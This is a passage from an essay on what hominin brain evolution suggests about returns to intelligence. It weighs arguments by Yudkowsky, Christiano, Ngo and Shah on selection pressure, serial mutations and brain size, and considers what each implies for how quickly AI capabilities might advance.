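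Average brain size can also rise before any variant becomes universal. Suppose 1,000 variants each add 0.02 standard deviations of brain size per copy. If each becomes one percentage point more common, the average rises by 0.4 standard deviations, since each person has two copies of every gene.

Each variant's advantage can be tiny. The fossil trend required only about 0.02% more offspring per standard deviation of brain size, so a variant that adds 0.02 standard deviations has an advantage of 0.0004%. In a population of 10,000, that makes it only about 8% more likely to become universal than a variant with no effect, so its fate depends almost entirely on chance. Across thousands of variants, however, such small biases can produce a steady trend.

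Selection on many variants thus escapes the limit that Yudkowsky describes, at least for traits such as brain size, where random changes may increase the trait about as often as they decrease it. Selection is less likely to escape the limit for an intricate new brain mechanism, because most random changes to the mechanism would be harmful and selection would have to favour the rare helpful ones more strongly.

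Variation in brain size sets another limit on how far returns could have fallen, and this limit supports Yudkowsky's conclusion better than the fixation formulas do. When selection acts on many variants, the return is the genetic variance, so an eightfold fall in returns would make the typical genetic difference between individuals about 2.8 times smaller. This does not seem to have happened to brain size. Living people's brains still vary by about 10% of the average, and about half or more of that variance is heritable. Heritability cannot exceed one, so unless earlier hominins varied much more around their own average, percentage growth per unit of pressure has fallen by half at most.

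Under that condition, steady percentage growth in brain size also rules out an eightfold rise in the net pressure on it. Intelligence could still have become eight times as useful, but then something else, such as the energy needs of a larger brain, must have offset most of the increase.

The same reasoning is less conclusive for cognition, because nobody knows how much australopithecines differed in ability on a scale that also applies to us. Still, living people differ a great deal. Yudkowsky mentions the mathematician John von Neumann, who was far more productive than most people without a brain twice the usual size. Upbringing and opportunity explain part of such differences, but there is no sign that useful genetic variation had run out by the time of *Homo sapiens*.

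### Serial steps

The human brain looks mostly like an enlarged chimpanzee brain, without the many new organs one might expect if the pressure on brains became so much stronger. Yudkowsky's explanation is that complex designs have to evolve in sequence. If mutation B helps only individuals who already have mutation A, selection cannot favour B much until A is common. If mutation C requires both, A and B must both be common before selection can favour C much.

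In a population of 10,000, a mutation with a 1% advantage takes about 1,800 generations to become universal. The 127,600 generations of Gingerich's fossil series are enough for about 70 such mutations in a row, or somewhat more if each can start spreading before the last has become universal. Many unrelated improvements can spread at the same time, but they do not make the sequence longer.

This explains why a large increase in selection would not have produced an entirely new brain, but it doesn't show that returns stayed as high. Stronger selection on each mutation shortens every step in a sequence of mutations, but selecting for more mutations at once does not shorten the sequence. If pressure quadruples and complex abilities improve only twice as fast, the return per unit of pressure halves, even though minds have not become harder to improve. If the pressure later dropped to its old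 level, the return would recover.

Serial steps therefore weaken the connection between hominin evolution and AI. They make it more likely that returns fell when selection intensified, but they could also explain the fall regardless of how intelligent hominins already were. Engineers can design several interdependent parts together, so they need not face the same delay.

### Why no other species caught up

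Yudkowsky's argument from the lack of rivals is weakened, but not completely defeated, if chimpanzees were under less pressure to become cleverer. Steeply diminishing returns would keep species close together in intelligence even if they had undergone very different amounts of selection. If returns are logarithmic to base ten, for example, a species with a tenth of the leader's cumulative selection is only one unit behind, and one with a thousandth is only three units behind.

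Under such returns, the gap could be this large only if apes had almost no lasting selection for higher ability. That is quite possible, because a species whose brain is already the best size for its way of life can stay that way indefinitely. Isler and van Schaik's limit for mothers who raise their young alone would also have held ape brains back. The gap would then show a difference in selection pressure rather than good returns.

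Also, the relevant rivals in the later period were other hominins, not chimpanzees. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours and survived until about 40,000 years ago, so the leading hominin had close competitors for most of the last half million years. A comparison of living species leaves these competitors out, and our ancestors may have helped eliminate them. But Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* had a recent common ancestor and probably faced similar pressures, so they would have stayed close in intelligence under constant returns too.

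### The equilibrium size of the brain

Yudkowsky also infers rising returns from the size of the brain. The body can spend energy on any organ. If a little more energy improved reproduction more in the immune system than in the brain, selection would move energy to the immune system. A species near equilibrium therefore gets about the same reproductive benefit from the last unit of energy in each organ.

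If more thinking would bring little benefit, better wiring should shrink the brain, much as a household that already has enough light will use efficient bulbs to cut its electricity bill. But efficient lighting can also lead people to use so much more light that they spend more overall, which economists call the Jevons paradox. Since hominin brains grew to several times their original size, Yudkowsky concludes that improvements in their design made further brain tissue more valuable.

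Better design and larger size could also have reinforced each other. An improvement that makes every part of the brain 1% more effective is more useful in a large brain than in a small one. Yudkowsky compares this to an innovation that costs a million dollars and raises efficiency by 1%, which is a terrible investment for a company worth ten million dollars but a great one for a company worth a billion.

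The argument assumes that energy was equally hard to get throughout. If food becomes richer, the drawback of another millilitre of brain shrinks, and the brain grows until the benefit has fallen to match. In the earlier example of a brain that becomes easier to feed, its size triples while the benefit of an extra 100 ml falls from 2% more offspring to 0.67%. Growth therefore shows only that the benefits of a larger brain rose relative to its drawbacks. Competition could also have raised the benefits without any improvement in the brain's design.

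The change from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* required a brain only three to four times as large. Regardless of selection pressure, this counts against theories in which each cognitive gain needs vastly more brain tissue or, by analogy, vastly more computing power. It does not rule out milder diminishing returns, such as an equal gain from each doubling of size.

Yudkowsky himself sees signs that returns levelled off recently. Some people have unusually large heads without having endangered their mothers at birth, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do, so difficult births alone don't explain why human brains stopped growing. He infers that selection for larger brains has not been strong in very recent evolution. This could be because extra thinking helped people reproduce less than it had before, or because extra brain tissue added less to their thinking. Only the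 second explanation would be a diminishing return in the sense that matters for AI, and we can't tell from skulls which is correct.

### Whether the target of selection changed

Some people also use the comparison with chimpanzees to argue that AI might advance suddenly, because humans became vastly more capable within a few million years of separating from chimpanzees. In 2018 Paul Christiano replied that human abilities grew suddenly because evolution had not previously been selecting for them.

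According to Christiano, chimpanzees are barely selected for their ability to make technology, do science or accumulate culture. Simple changes might have made them much better at these things, but natural selection does not favor a change for benefits that arrive many generations later. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little by passing on their knowledge, even if their group gains a great deal. But AI developers will aim for usefulness throughout, so he expects the usefulness of AI to grow more smoothly. He predicts that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

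Christiano attributes a jump in the rate of gain to a jump in selection pressure. If selection for cultural ability suddenly became a hundred times stronger, progress could become a hundred times faster with no change in returns. Yudkowsky largely agrees. In his 2013 report, he mentions increasing returns as a possible explanation of the gap between chimpanzees and humans, but adds that rising selection pressure makes it impossible to be confident of this. Rising pressure therefore weakens both the case that returns increased and the case that they held steady.

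In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo examined Christiano's argument. He considered three explanations of why other animals lack advanced cultural skills such as language and teaching, and estimated how likely each was to be the most important. The last column relates these explanations to the terms used here.

| Explanation | Ngo's estimate | What was low |
|---|---|---|
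| Cultural skills are of little use without other human-level abilities | 40% | Pressure |
| Cultural skills would be useful, but selection does not directly favour them | 45% | Pressure |
| Cultural skills are too complex to evolve without those other abilities | 15% | Returns |

Ngo gives a total probability of 85% to explanations in which selection pressure was low, but these explanations have different implications for AI. If culture is useless until copying is accurate enough or groups are large enough, its value rises abruptly once that threshold is reached. AI systems might then cross a similar threshold even if developers aim for usefulness from the start. Christiano's argument fits best with the explanation that evolution selected only weakly for an ability that would already have been useful.

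Evolution might not select for such an ability because language needs a listener who trusts the speaker and a speaker with some reason to share what they know. Ngo objects that other kinds of helpful behaviour have overcome these obstacles, for example by starting among relatives. If simple culture would have been even more useful to chimpanzees, it is hard to see why it did not develop in the same way.

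Ngo also doubts that developers will avoid evolution's oversights. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after an influential critique, and someone who had never seen culture would probably not have predicted its value. Developers may also have to train AI systems on tasks that are easy to measure and hope that broader abilities follow, as happened with the language model GPT-3. He gives a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement. He calls these estimates very rough and has moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

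Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that simple changes must have existed, since humans evolved from apes. Ngo answered that by "simple" he meant a change that moderate selection could produce in perhaps 100,000 years. That is long enough for a large change. If the lowest-scoring one in 1,000 individuals failed to reproduce in each generation, a trait with a heritability of 0.5 would shift by almost seven standard deviations in that time, about half the total rise in hominin brain size. Selection for culture could therefore plausibly have changed chimpanzees a great deal, provided that the necessary variation existed and that each improvement worked without an ability they lacked.

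Shah thought the important difference was what each process selects for, and replied with an analogy. A physics student who eventually needs abstract algebra may learn it very quickly, because years of physics have provided most of the background. A graph of the student's skill at algebra would show a sudden jump, but only because the student had been trying to learn physics until then. Shah also asked whether a monkey with a slight talent for culture would have more offspring. No one has measured that selection pressure.

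In 2021, Yudkowsky responded to Christiano by arguing that chimpanzees are of little use because their intelligence is not general, whereas brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals could also build nuclear plants. He reasoned that because natural selection had added relatively few genes to an ape, a small change in design must be able to greatly change what a mind can do. He accepted that progress might look somewhat different if developers aimed directly at generality. But he thought Christiano had given no reason to expect smooth progress, other than that evolution had a different target.

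Part of this reply holds even if selection pressure rose enormously. The limit on serial steps means that a few million years cannot have produced a very long sequence of interdependent changes, so the essential difference between the two brains may be fairly simple. But even a simple improvement could have required strong selection on thousands of variants.

It is also unclear how much of the leap came from individual brains. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), attributes the leap to cultural transmission, and Yudkowsky had warned in 2013 that the moon landing reflects our numbers and our ability to communicate as well as the power of a single brain. This weakens Yudkowsky's argument about returns, because the more of the late progress came from accumulated knowledge, the less individual cognition improved after *Homo erectus*. If selection was also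 stronger in that period, this smaller improvement took more selection pressure to produce.
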